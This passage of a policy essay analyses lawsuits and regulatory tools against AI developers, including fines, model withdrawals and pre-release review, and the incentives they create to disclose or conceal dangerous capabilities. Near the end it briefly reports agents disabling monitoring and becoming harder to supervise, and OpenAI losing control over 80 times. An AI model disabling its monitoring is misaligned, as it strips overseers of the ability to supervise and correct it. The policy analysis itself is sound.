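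The state wants civil penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices, and any profits the company made from the practices in question. Taking away profits lowers the fine needed for deterrence, because a company that is caught loses its gain as well as paying the fine. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the fine has to exceed four times the gain instead of five. For a gain of $32 million, that is $128 million instead of $160 million. The difference is small because the company still keeps its whole gain in the 80% of cases in which it goes unpunished. At an 80% chance of punishment, the fine would only have to exceed a quarter of the gain. Profits from a flawed experiment are also hard to measure, since OpenAI did not sell the experiment.

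A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any money it had to pay. A judge could enforce the order in future, and it could cover testing that a safety report written for a release may leave out.

### Other claims that safety statements were deceptive

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it was not. For example, it alleges that advertisements showed ChatGPT managing people's healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is suing on ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

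Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they also accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built in protections for young users and will keep improving the model.

These suits concern advertising and assurances to users, which are easier to challenge in court than a safety case. A parent can testify that she relied on a promise that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, but few people could say the same of a claim that a model can't help with a cyberattack. Still, if the states win, developers will have to be able to support any safety claim they make to the public, including claims taken from a safety case.

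Florida's decision to sue Altman personally could give executives more reason to ask what a safety report left out than a fine on OpenAI would. Shareholders pay most of a company's fine, often years after the executives who took the risk have received their bonuses, whereas an executive who is sued might have to pay personally. The risk is that executives will ask their staff not to tell them about problems, because knowing makes them easier to blame.

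After the break-in, fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve all relevant records and protect employees who report harmful or unlawful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also told it to stop the testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could continue safely. This last demand puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. But OpenAI could refuse and wait for a lawsuit, because the letter is not a court order.

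### Forcing a model off the market

The US government has already shown that it can stop a product quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which are normally meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

A withdrawal like this can cost far more than a fine. Judging by its reported growth, Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or about $2.4 billion over 19 days at that rate. If the two models accounted for a tenth of that and their users did not switch to Anthropic's other models, the company would have lost about $240 million in sales, 240 times the maximum fine for an SB 53 violation. If breaking a rule brought a 14% chance of such a loss, the expected loss would exceed the assumed $32 million from releasing a model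 a week early.

The government also wants to see models before release. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days in advance. The order says it does not require licensing. However, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

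### Whether stopping a model rewards candour

Officials can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model even if the developer was honest about the danger. If a developer lies about a model that turns out to be harmless, it may have to pay a fine for the false statement but can keep selling the model. This is the right result for public safety, but it can discourage developers from telling officials about danger.

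Suppose a developer discovers that its model has an alarming skill. If it tells the government, there is a 40% chance that officials will keep the model off the market for 19 days, at a cost of $240 million, so the expected cost of telling them is $96 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that officials will find out and impose the same 19 days, for an expected cost of $24 million. The developer saves $72 million on average by keeping quiet.

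Officials could reverse this in two ways. They could keep a model off the market more than four times as long when the developer has hidden the problem, for at least 77 days compared with 19. Or they could find hidden problems more than 40% of the time. Giving government testers access before release could help them do this, because they may discover the skill even if the developer doesn't mention it. The testers would need enough time and expertise, and 30 days is not long if the developer doesn't tell them where to look.

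Developers also need to know how officials will treat them. If a government publishes the conditions under which it will delay or withdraw a model, and promises a shorter review to companies that report problems early, a developer can see that it will probably fare better by being honest. If the framework is secret, a developer has no basis for that expectation. It may conclude that the outcome depends on its relations with the administration, in which case it will put more effort into those relations than into its safety report.

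California's suit creates a similar difficulty. The state quotes OpenAI's admission that it lost control more than 80 times, and Boone reports that the complaint also cites the company's disclosures in October and November about agents disabling monitoring and becoming harder to supervise. Another developer could read the complaint and decide to publish less. It could also decide that OpenAI should have told the state everything, since the state complains at length about what OpenAI withheld. The effect on other companies will probably depend on whether a court treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce the penalty.

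In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided that the violation involved no crime or accident and the pilot has a clean recent record. Regulators can still fix the reported problem. An AI regulator could likewise waive the fine for a developer that promptly reports a dangerous result, while keeping the model off the market until it is safe. Because the developer would lose sales during the delay, it would still have a reason to hide the result, so the regulator would also need a much harsher penalty for concealment.
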